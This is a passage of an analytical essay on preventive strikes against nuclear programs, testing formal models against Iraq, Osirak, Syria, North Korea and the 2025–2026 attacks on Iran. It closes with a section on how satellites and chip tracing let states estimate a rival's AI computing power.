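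By the late 1990s, many officials had concluded that containment was failing. The United States had first hoped a coup would remove Saddam, but by 1996 his security services had broken up or driven out the opposition groups the CIA supported. In Coe's account, some officials already wanted an unprovoked war, but they lacked public support until the attacks of September 11, 2001, made Americans willing to consider one.

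He assumes that Saddam was no better off under containment than in a war he was almost certain to lose, which conflicts with his claim that Saddam would have done anything to preserve his regime. His explanation still holds if Saddam strongly preferred containment. The United States would then weigh only the harm to itself from containment and from war, and the harm that sanctions did to Iraqis would matter only as far as Americans cared about it or it hurt them diplomatically.

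### Did the inspections matter?

The two accounts differ most clearly over the weapons inspections of the winter of 2002 to 2003. Good inspections should have made an attack less attractive if the United States attacked because it could not tell whether Iraq had a program, but their results should have made no difference if it attacked because containment had become too expensive. Coe takes the second view and argues that a confident report that Iraq had disarmed would not have removed the real reason for war.

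Inspectors returned, found no nuclear program and did not prevent the war. This seems at first to favor him, but it can also be consistent with Debs and Monteiro's model. Suppose officials were 80 percent sure that Iraq had a program and thought that inspectors would find 70 percent of such programs. A report of nothing should have lowered their belief to 55 percent, far above a 5 percent threshold for attacking. It would have removed the reason to attack only if inspectors could find almost 99 percent of programs.

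Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the refusal to wait. Blix wanted some more months for inspections, and the agencies did not expect an Iraqi-made bomb before 2007. Unless Iraq bought nuclear material abroad, a short delay would have added little risk, and inspections during that time might have shown that the war was unnecessary.

Delay did have another drawback. The inspectors were back because the United States had begun massing an army on Iraq's borders, and that army could not stay indefinitely. If it had gone home, Iraq might have stopped cooperating. A government worried only about a hidden program could therefore have had a reason to strike before its troops left. But the expense of keeping an army in the Gulf so that inspections would work is also a cost of containment, which brings this explanation closer to Coe's.

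Coe's account also fits how officials handled the inspectors' results. Nine days after ElBaradei's report, Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. Coe argues that the administration exaggerated threatening intelligence and ignored reassuring reports because it needed evidence to sell a war it had already chosen. Lake's account predicts much the same behavior from officials who sincerely believed the weapons existed and discounted contrary evidence. The way officials handled the evidence therefore suggests that they were not calmly updating their beliefs, but it cannot show whether they were insincere or mistaken.

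Documents written before the inspections are more useful. In July 2002, British officials recorded that the head of their foreign intelligence service, back from Washington, thought people there now saw military action as inevitable. That was three months before the National Intelligence Estimate and four before the inspectors returned. The record supports Coe's claim that the inspectors' findings came too late to affect the decision, but not his claim that the cost of containment was the reason for it. Plans to cancel the invasion if Iraq passed inspection would be strong evidence for Debs and Monteiro. For Coe, the equivalent would be a cabinet paper concluding that war would be cheaper than containment.

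The war's timing is less decisive evidence about its cause. Coe asks why the United States did not invade in the early 1990s, when inspectors caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment and many countries supported strikes against it. If concealment and the fear of a bomb caused the war, they should have caused one then. Debs and Monteiro have two possible answers. Inspectors were in the country until 1998, which made detection more likely, and September 11 made American leaders more afraid of what an armed Iraq might do. But some of the war's advocates had called for it before September 11, which suggests that a new fear of terrorism was not their original motive.

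### Why did Saddam Hussein not prove his innocence?

Iraq could not easily document that it had disarmed, because in the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons without keeping records that would satisfy inspectors. It could still have let inspectors go anywhere and interview anyone, but for years it did not.

A common explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might have the weapons. Iran had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, and Kurds and Shia Muslims had risen against him in 1991. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) cites the notes of an FBI agent who interviewed Saddam after his capture. According to the notes, Saddam said he had kept inspectors out because he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react.

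Saddam Hussein's statement may mean that he was bluffing about chemical weapons. It may also mean that he did not want Iran to learn where his army was weak, which would be a reason for secrecy even if everyone knew he had no such weapons. He was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, so his statement needs to be supported by other evidence.

Coe rejects bluffing as a cause of the war. Revealing Iraq's weakness would have risked a fight with Iran or with rebels, both much weaker than the United States. Saddam might accept some risk of an American attack to keep up a bluff, but he would not choose certain defeat. Once the American threat became credible in 2002, he readmitted the inspectors and cooperated more fully than he had in years.

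This argument explains the years before 2002 only if Saddam thought an invasion unlikely, and captured Iraqi records suggest that he did. Kevin Woods and his colleagues, who studied the records for the US military, found that he expected France and Russia to restrain the United States and doubted that American troops would come all the way to Baghdad. In one recording that Schram quotes, an adviser tells Saddam that the Americans would use air strikes rather than send troops, because of their "horrific experience in Somalia".

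### How success with limited strikes can invite a war

The adviser had a recent example. In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox and then stopped. Saddam told the FBI that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. Schram argues that the United States may have weakened its threat of invasion by showing that it was good at limited strikes.

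In Schram's model, the target openly chooses how much to invest in future strength. The declining state can accept this, go to war, or use limited force to undo part of the gain, which Schram calls "hassling". The target knows roughly how good the declining state is at limited strikes, but not exactly how willing it is to use them. A declining state that finds limited strikes easy will tolerate a bigger investment before going to war, because it can undo part of the gain afterward.

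Suppose the declining state has an 80 percent chance of being the willing type and a 20 percent chance of being reluctant. A war would subtract 0.1 from the declining state's payoff and 0.4 from the target's, and the target would win with probability 0.5 if it had not invested. Schram's example compares two levels of skill at limited strikes.

| | Lower skill | Higher skill |
|---|---|---|
| Most the target can invest before the reluctant type goes to war | 0.625 | 0.65 |
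| Most it can invest before the willing type goes to war | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Target's average payoff from the cautious choice | 0.395 | 0.17 |
| Target's average payoff from the bold choice | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| Declining state's average payoff | 0.44 | 0.40 |

If the declining state has lower skill, the target would gain only 0.05 in extra strength by risking war with the reluctant type, so it avoids that risk. If the skill is higher, caution gains the target little, because the willing type would undo most of that gain. Risking war now adds 0.175, so the target takes the risk. Both states end up worse off on average, even though the only change is that the declining state has improved a useful skill.

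Schram treats Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors as its investment, because the refusal visibly protected military secrets and so Iraq's strength in a future war. This is reasonable for a model without hidden programs, but it leaves out the suspicion of a hidden program, which made the refusal so dangerous. The target in the model also chooses its investment only once and cannot take it back, whereas Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and was invaded anyway. The model therefore explains why Iraq risked keeping inspectors out for the previous four years better than it explains the invasion.

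Schram acknowledges that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved if the United States had been worse at limited strikes. A leader who doubted that Americans would accept casualties might have taken the same risk.

### Inspectors as a military threat

In the inspection game of Jelnov and colleagues, an unarmed target may refuse inspectors because admitting them is humiliating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives a more concrete reason to refuse, which is that access that shows whether a state is building weapons can also show how to attack it. Inspectors may note where air defenses are, and some may be spies who recruit informers or help organize a coup.

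They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam. The fear had some basis, since American policy was to replace him, and newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The organizations that guarded Saddam had also helped hide his weapons, so inspectors investigating concealment had to look closely at his bodyguards.

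In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and chooses whether to allow monitoring. For an arms control deal to work, monitoring must be good enough that this state would rather keep the deal than cheat, but it must not help the other state so much that the other state would rather attack.

The running example can show the conflict. War is worth 0.6 to the declining state and 0.2 to an unarmed target, and a finished weapon would raise the target's value to 0.6. Suppose the weapon costs nothing to pursue and each period of cheating succeeds with probability λ = 0.2. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, the target keeps the deal only if its share is at least

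0.2 + 0.4λ/(λ + τ(1 − λ)).

The declining state keeps the rest and honors the deal only if that share is worth at least as much as an attack. The last two columns give the assumed values of an attack when inspections expose few military secrets and when they expose many.

| Chance of detecting cheating (τ) | Share the target needs | What the declining state keeps | Value of attacking, few secrets exposed | Value of attacking, many secrets exposed |
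|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With poor monitoring, no deal is possible because the target needs too large a reward to stay honest. Better monitoring makes a deal possible if inspections expose few secrets. If they expose many, each improvement in monitoring also makes an attack more attractive, and no level of inspection in the table allows a deal.

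Iraq could have let inspectors look everywhere to end the uncertainty, but that would have given a hostile government information useful for an attack. Openness would have saved Saddam only if the United States had then left him alone, and it had given him little reason to expect that. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. The United States thus had a commitment problem of its own, since it could not credibly promise to stop punishing Iraq once Iraq complied.

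Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in the years between the world wars. France wanted intrusive inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which governments could count by ordinary spying, without inspections. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators likewise agreed mostly to limits that each side could check for itself.

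## Do other strikes and near-strikes fit the models?

Several explanations fit the war in Iraq, so political scientists have compared many attacks and near-attacks to decide between them. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet member authorized one that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

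Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two governments had different foreign policy interests. They found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for past fighting, nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

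Most of the strikes took place during wars that had other causes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen since 1941, starting with a failed British commando raid on a Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Fuhrmann finds only a handful of attacks outside ongoing wars. There were also several near-attacks. President Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear program, and his options included tactical nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

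These histories do not fit well with the statistical finding about costs. Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation, and the United States did not strike Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it expected heavy military costs. A test based on so few attacks can easily miss the influence of costs. If retaliation would be ruinous, governments may also reject an attack before any minister argues for it, and such cases never enter the data.

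### Hostility and progress

Bas and Coe reached a different conclusion using much the same list of attacks. In their model the declining state waits until success seems near, so they added a measure of how close each program looked at the time, based on US intelligence estimates collected by Montgomery and Mount. They counted a program as near success if the estimate's most likely range began within four years.

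Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's results. The data cover 219 cases, each presumably one program in one year. When a program seemed near success, the likelihood of an attack was about 6 percent, compared with 1.9 percent otherwise, and serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely. Bas and Coe conclude that a program's progress, and intelligence about that progress, explain most of what happened.

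The result about actual attacks rests on very few events. Even if all 219 cases had been near success, a 6 percent attack rate would mean only about 13 attacks, so the true number must be smaller. Reclassifying one or two would change the rates a good deal, and the classification takes judgment. Bas and Coe exclude the 1993 American strike on Iraq's Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant because they regard it as a punishment aimed at a site known to be inactive, but Fuhrmann writes that it significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods.

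Israel's two best-known raids, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, also count against the idea that attackers wait until a program is close to success. Bas and Coe code both programs as far from success because neither country had finished the reactor it needed.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than Bas and Coe suggest. Past wars and types of government change slowly, so they help to explain which programs are in danger, while a program's progress helps to explain when it is in danger. Israel never attacked Algeria, which may have wanted a bomb, and Fuhrmann thinks one reason is that the two countries had never fought a major war. Bas and Coe also rely on hostility when they set aside the early American and British programs, arguing that no state was in a position to attack them.

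The measure of progress may also depend partly on hostility toward the target. Bas and Coe note that the United States pays less attention to the programs of friendlier states. If governments also tend to assume the worst about their enemies, their estimates of "near success" partly reflect how much they fear those enemies.

### The programs that never started

Both studies leave out states that never started a program because they feared attack. Suppose 100 states with powerful enemies would like a bomb. Sixty expect their rivals to detect a program and attack it, so they never start one. The other 40 expect to escape detection or to be too dangerous to attack. Thirty of them start programs, and rivals attack three. A researcher who lists nuclear programs counts 30 programs and three attacks, and may conclude that the threat of preventive war hardly matters, even though it stopped 60 states.

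Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that when detection is good enough, no state arms and nobody attacks, so there is nothing to record. The programs that do enter the data are disproportionately those whose governments thought they could arm without being stopped. This selection may also help explain why attackers seem indifferent to retaliation. If the target's ability to retaliate affects both its decision to start a program and its rival's decision to attack, comparing only the programs that exist mixes the two effects.

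A list of programs also omits countries that a rival wrongly suspected of having one and nearly attacked, so it cannot show how often preventive wars are mistaken. Individual cases at least show what a government knew when it decided whether to attack.

| Case | What the declining state knew | What it did not know | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | That a program almost certainly existed | Where the main sites were and when the bomb would come | Did not attack |
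| North Korea, 1994 | The main site, and that the declared figures did not add up | How much plutonium North Korea already had | Prepared to attack, then made a deal |
| Syria, 2007 | That Syria was secretly building a reactor | How Syria would get from a reactor to a weapon | Israel attacked and the United States declined to |
| Iraq, 1981 | Where the reactor was and who had supplied it | What Iraq meant to do with it | Israel attacked |

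### Knowing that a program exists but not where

American officials after 1945 assumed that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, so the case does not fit the model in which the declining state is unsure whether a program exists. Secrecy still protected the Soviet Union by hiding the sites. The United States could not bomb plants it had not located, and the only alternative was a general war against a huge country. Hiding a program's location therefore raises C, the cost of preventive war, even when its existence is known. Neither Debs and Monteiro nor Bas and Coe include this effect in their models.

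Spaniel applies his model of war exhaustion to the same case, arguing that the United States was too worn out just after 1945 to credibly threaten another great war. He contrasts this with Cuba in 1962, when photographs from U-2 spy planes made a precise strike on Soviet missiles possible.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, offers a competing moral explanation. It argues that the most important reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. It adds that the diplomat George Kennan expected Stalin to be much less adventurous than Hitler. The aversion was not absolute, since Kennedy considered attacking China less than twenty years later.

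### A threat that led to a deal

In North Korea the United States knew where to strike. The crisis began when the International Atomic Energy Agency found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later wrote that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it." In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

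This fits Coe's result that a deal becomes possible when the declining state would otherwise be willing to attack, but it also shows why such deals are fragile. North Korea held its first nuclear test in 2006. Bas and Coe infer from American estimates that by 2001 US analysts believed North Korea had had weapons since the mid-1990s. On that reading, the chance to prevent a North Korean weapon by striking had passed before anyone was sure of it.

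### The same reactor, two decisions

The Syrian case comes closest to Debs and Monteiro's model. Syria secretly built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. American intelligence identified the site in 2005, and Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria then bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

Israel had first asked the United States to destroy the reactor. George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could easily have done so, but that bombing a country without warning or a stated justification "would create severe blowback." The two governments decided differently, presumably because Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb and the United States had more to lose from another unannounced war in the Middle East. In the models' terms, E was higher for Israel and C was higher for the United States.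 Memoirs tend to give respectable reasons, but Bush was admitting that concern about foreign reaction had decided the matter, which is some evidence against the finding that condemnation has no effect.

Israel attacked the Iraqi and Syrian programs without waiting until they were closer to a bomb. In Bas and Coe's model, waiting does not make an attack harder, but in practice it can. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so a single raid could set the whole program back. Once a reactor is running, bombing it can spread radioactive material, and once a program has several sites, a single raid is no longer enough. An attacker that expects to lose its best chance may strike a program that is still years from success.

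### Does a strike buy time?

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 is the usual example of a successful preventive strike. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was not secret, since France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors monitored it. Israel acted on its view of Saddam Hussein's intentions. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed.

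Bas and Coe rely for this case on the work of the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. She found that Iraq intended Osirak to give its scientists experience, not to produce plutonium for weapons. They would need that experience if Iraq later acquired a larger reactor outside international control. The raid set off a far more focused and determined effort to get a bomb. By the time the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991, Iraq was almost able to make one.

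In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, a strike always delays the target by N periods. Bas and Coe similarly treat the 1981 raid in their data as sending Iraq's program back to stage one. But a strike can also change how hard the target tries. Suppose an unhurried program has a 5 percent chance per period of passing stage one and a 10 percent chance per period of finishing a weapon in stage two, which puts it 29 periods from a bomb on average. A strike sends it back to the start, but the angry government now works hard enough to raise its chance of passing stage one to 20 percent per period. The bomb is then 14 periods away on average, 15 fewer than before the strike.

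If the same strike had hit a program already in stage two, about ten periods from success, it would have pushed the bomb back to 14 periods away. An attack on an advanced, determined program can delay the bomb even if it provokes the target, while an attack on a half-hearted program may bring the bomb closer. This makes an early strike riskier than its success rate suggests, because the attacker often knows least about a program's purpose when the program is easiest to destroy.

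Iraq's acceleration does not prove that leaving Osirak alone would have been safer. Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway, and with a reactor and trained scientists he might have got one sooner. Ten years after the raid he still had none, although it took another war to stop him. Other strikes delayed weapons programs by varying amounts. An Allied air raid in November 1943 set back heavy water production in Norway by a few months. In 1991, American bombers missed some Iraqi facilities because American planners did not know about them, and inspectors later found and dismantled much of what was left. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor.

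### What was known about Iran

In June 2025, Iran had many nuclear sites and almost daily inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A bomb normally needs about 90 percent, and the 2015 nuclear agreement had set a limit of 3.67 percent. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

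Officials disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency and Western governments say that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003. She also called Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said when the bombing began that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. President Trump said that Gabbard was wrong.

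The main uncertainty about Iran was whether it intended to build a bomb, since its capacity to do so was known. As with India before 1974, the government might not yet have decided to build one, although most of the work was done and visible. If the American assessment was right, Iran had gone more than twenty years without finishing a weapon it was increasingly able to make, which the target in Bas and Coe's model would never do.

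Their condition for an attack can still show why intent mattered so much. In the earlier example with the milder weapon, the declining state attacks a stage-two program if it has more than an 8.3 percent chance of producing a weapon in the next period. Suppose that Iran, if it decided to build a bomb, had a 0.9 probability of finishing one within a period. An attack would then be worthwhile if the chance of Iran deciding to build one were above about 9 percent per period. Two governments that agreed on how much uranium Iran had could still disagree about attacking if one put that chance at 5 percent and the other at 15 percent.

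Iran's case also involved some hidden action. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, the day Israel began bombing.

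Debs and Monteiro's model predicts peace when the declining state is sure to see the target arm, yet Israel attacked Iran in 2025 despite near-daily inspections. One reason may be that the prediction requires a long enough delay between the decision to arm and the finished weapon. Iran had stored so much nearly weapons-grade uranium that Israel could doubt it would have time to strike. The harm Israel could expect from a war had also fallen, because it had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. That would explain the attack even if Iran's intentions had not changed.

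### What the bombing hid

Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Trump said Iran's nuclear program was "obliterated." A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, leaked within days, estimated a delay of a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Officials were still arguing about the damage in November 2026, when Iran again refused to send its uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026).

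The estimates partly measured different things. Bombs can destroy enrichment halls and leave the uranium already enriched there intact. The larger uncertainty was about the stockpile, and the attack added to that uncertainty. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an agency report, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran agreed in Cairo to an inspection procedure, but in November it declared that agreement void.

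In between, inspectors visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. European governments restored UN sanctions. By November 2025 the agency had reported losing "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium, so even if inspectors returned, they would not have an unbroken record of where it had been.

Debs and Monteiro treat the probability of detecting a secret program as fixed, but in Iran the strike lowered it. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that Iran is secretly rebuilding. If inspectors and satellites would detect 80 percent of such efforts within a year, a year without a detection lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. If satellites alone would detect only 30 percent, the same year lowers it only to 23 percent. A government that attacks when the estimate is above 12.5 percent would wait in the first case and attack in the second, even if Iran behaved the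 same way in both.

After June 2025, outsiders had to argue about both where Iran's declared uranium was and what Iran wanted, so the case involved hidden action as well as unknown intent. Before then, they could say where nearly all of that uranium was.

### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes. Trump said the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. A month earlier, the agency had warned Iran that, without information and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium. The opening strike killed Khamenei, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*, so the attack went well beyond nuclear sites.

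The attackers' return after eight months is what the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's game would predict if the first strike had caused only a short delay. But in that game both sides know how long a strike's effects last. Here the attackers had publicly disagreed about it, and they no longer had the inspectors who could have told them. A government that does not know whether it has delayed a rival's program by months or years may have to act as though the delay is only months.

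Fuhrmann had written that Iran was likely to respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Iran restricted traffic there and struck Israel and Gulf states that host American bases, and the United States blockaded Iran. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but smaller attacks continued and energy prices rose around the world. Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war* reports that anger over the war and fuel prices seems to have contributed to the Republicans' loss of both chambers of Congress in November. The attackers either expected these consequences and accepted them, which would fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's argument, or underestimated them, as Lake argues American leaders did in Iraq.

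The uranium stayed out of reach. In June, *Αποκάλυψη CNN* (Καϊσερλίδης, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran had mined the sites holding its stockpile and that Trump had shelved an operation to seize it. That month the two governments signed a memorandum in Islamabad and began detailed nuclear talks in Switzerland, according to *Trump's Iran gamble now enters its hardest phase*, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT reprinted by Iran Herald. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

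The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* covers the agency's report of November 13, 2026. Inspectors could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Grossi had said in March that much of the highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, but that is not evidence that Iran had.

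Iran's reasons for refusing inspectors resemble the ones Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq. Iran accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and the attacks in both 2025 and 2026 followed findings by the UN nuclear agency. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money could tempt inspectors to spy. *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Iran also refuses to discuss inspections while Trump threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. A state with a secret bomb program would make the same arguments, so the refusal cannot show whether Iran is hiding a weapons program or protecting its sites from another attack.

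By late November both governments had a commitment problem. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment, while Iran wanted assurance that the attacks would not start again. In Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’: US-Iran Nuclear Talks Stall Over Uranium Enrichment Dispute*, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it within two months and the war began again. In Chadefaux's model, states avoid such wars by removing the source of the feared shift in power, which here would mean Iran giving up its uranium. But Iran would then lose its main bargaining asset before it knew whether the promise of peace would be kept.

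On November 26 Trump said that if the United States struck again it would hit Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site near Natanz, but that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). The week before, he had said that a decision could wait until 2027. A government that watches a site and postpones an attack while it sees no progress is behaving much like Bas and Coe's declining state. But the fighting had not stopped, and Netanyahu was reportedly pressing for another air campaign. Araghchi said that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now."

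### Which predictions can be tested?

The evidence best supports Bas and Coe's prediction that governments consider attacking much more seriously when a program seems close to success. There is weaker evidence that they wait until then to attack. Israel struck Iraq and Syria early, while the attacks on Iran came after it had seemed within reach of a bomb for many years. The model would probably improve more by including the attacker's shrinking opportunities and changes in what it would lose by attacking than by measuring the target's progress better.

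Osirak and Iran are hard cases for the claim that visible programs do not cause wars. A defender of Debs and Monteiro can reply that Iraq's and Iran's intentions were hidden even though their buildings were visible. This is true, and it may be the right way to read both cases. But governments can almost always doubt one another's intentions. If hidden intent is enough to make a program count as hidden, few programs will count as visible, and the claim will be very hard to refute.

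Nobody can check the models' probabilities against this history. To test a prediction that war will occur in 83 percent of confrontations, a researcher would need many confrontations with similar stakes and costs, but there have been only a few peacetime strikes of any kind. Testing the predictions about how better intelligence changes the share of mistaken wars would require several such wars, but Iraq in 2003 is the only clear one. Researchers cannot detect deterred programs unless archives show that a leader wanted a bomb and gave up the idea for fear of attack.

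Outsiders also cannot tell whether the strikes on Iran slowed its path to a bomb or convinced its leaders that they needed one, because they cannot see the relevant records. Braut-Hegghammer's revised account of the Osirak raid appeared thirty years after it took place.

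## How much of a rival's AI progress can a state observe?

A government that feared a rival's AI program would want to know how much computing power the rival has, what it is training, how capable its unreleased models are, how much AI is speeding up its research, and what it uses the models for. Outsiders can estimate the computing power fairly well. They learn much less about the rest, and mostly from people inside the program.

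Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The strongest models need huge numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its owner might gain a decisive capability, the ability to impose terms on rivals, though others doubt that AI will give any state so much power.

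### Computing power

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so most large AI data centers have cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In *Methodology*, the research organization Epoch AI explains how it estimates cooling capacity from these photographs. Its analysts look for rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, then count the cooling units and multiply by the capacity of a unit that size. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

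Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee second, at about 946. Epoch reports that 80 percent of its estimates of a site's computing hardware power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin of error, New Carlisle's true figure could be from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the two sites is uncertain, though both are clearly large.

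The method also works in China, with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in 2023. Colored blurs on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning, helped analysts judge that the buildings had started operating. They put the site's power at 170 megawatts but had to estimate which chips it used. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that both sites used equally efficient chips would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity about two and a half times.

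Epoch estimates that it has found about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 percent. Only three of the 86 sites in its data are Chinese. *The Build-out*, a Globaïa website that uses Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. Governments have better satellites and can recruit informants, but the public cannot tell how much more they find.

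### Could a rival hide a data center?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be for satellites to miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing speed. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers of a kind usually found on much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 has equipment that looks like a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits inside a shipping container. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the detection threshold of 10,000 rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

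A rival could also deliberately hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site of 100,000 would be feasible under demanding conditions. Satellites could probably follow the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find, so a state that started looking late might miss it.

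A state can also track advanced chips, because very few companies can make them. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a million chips as powerful as the H100 would provide almost as much computing power as Colossus 2.

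A developer may not need one big site to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller clusters, which makes inspections less likely to detect the training.

### What is the rival training?

Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Heat images may show that a site is running, since chips that work around the clock keep it at a steady temperature. But a busy site may be training a new model or running existing ones for customers, and several companies may share it under secret contracts.

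Reporters sometimes learn details of AI projects that satellite images cannot show. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. According to people familiar with the project, DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. The building would look the same if DeepSeek later decided to use them for training.

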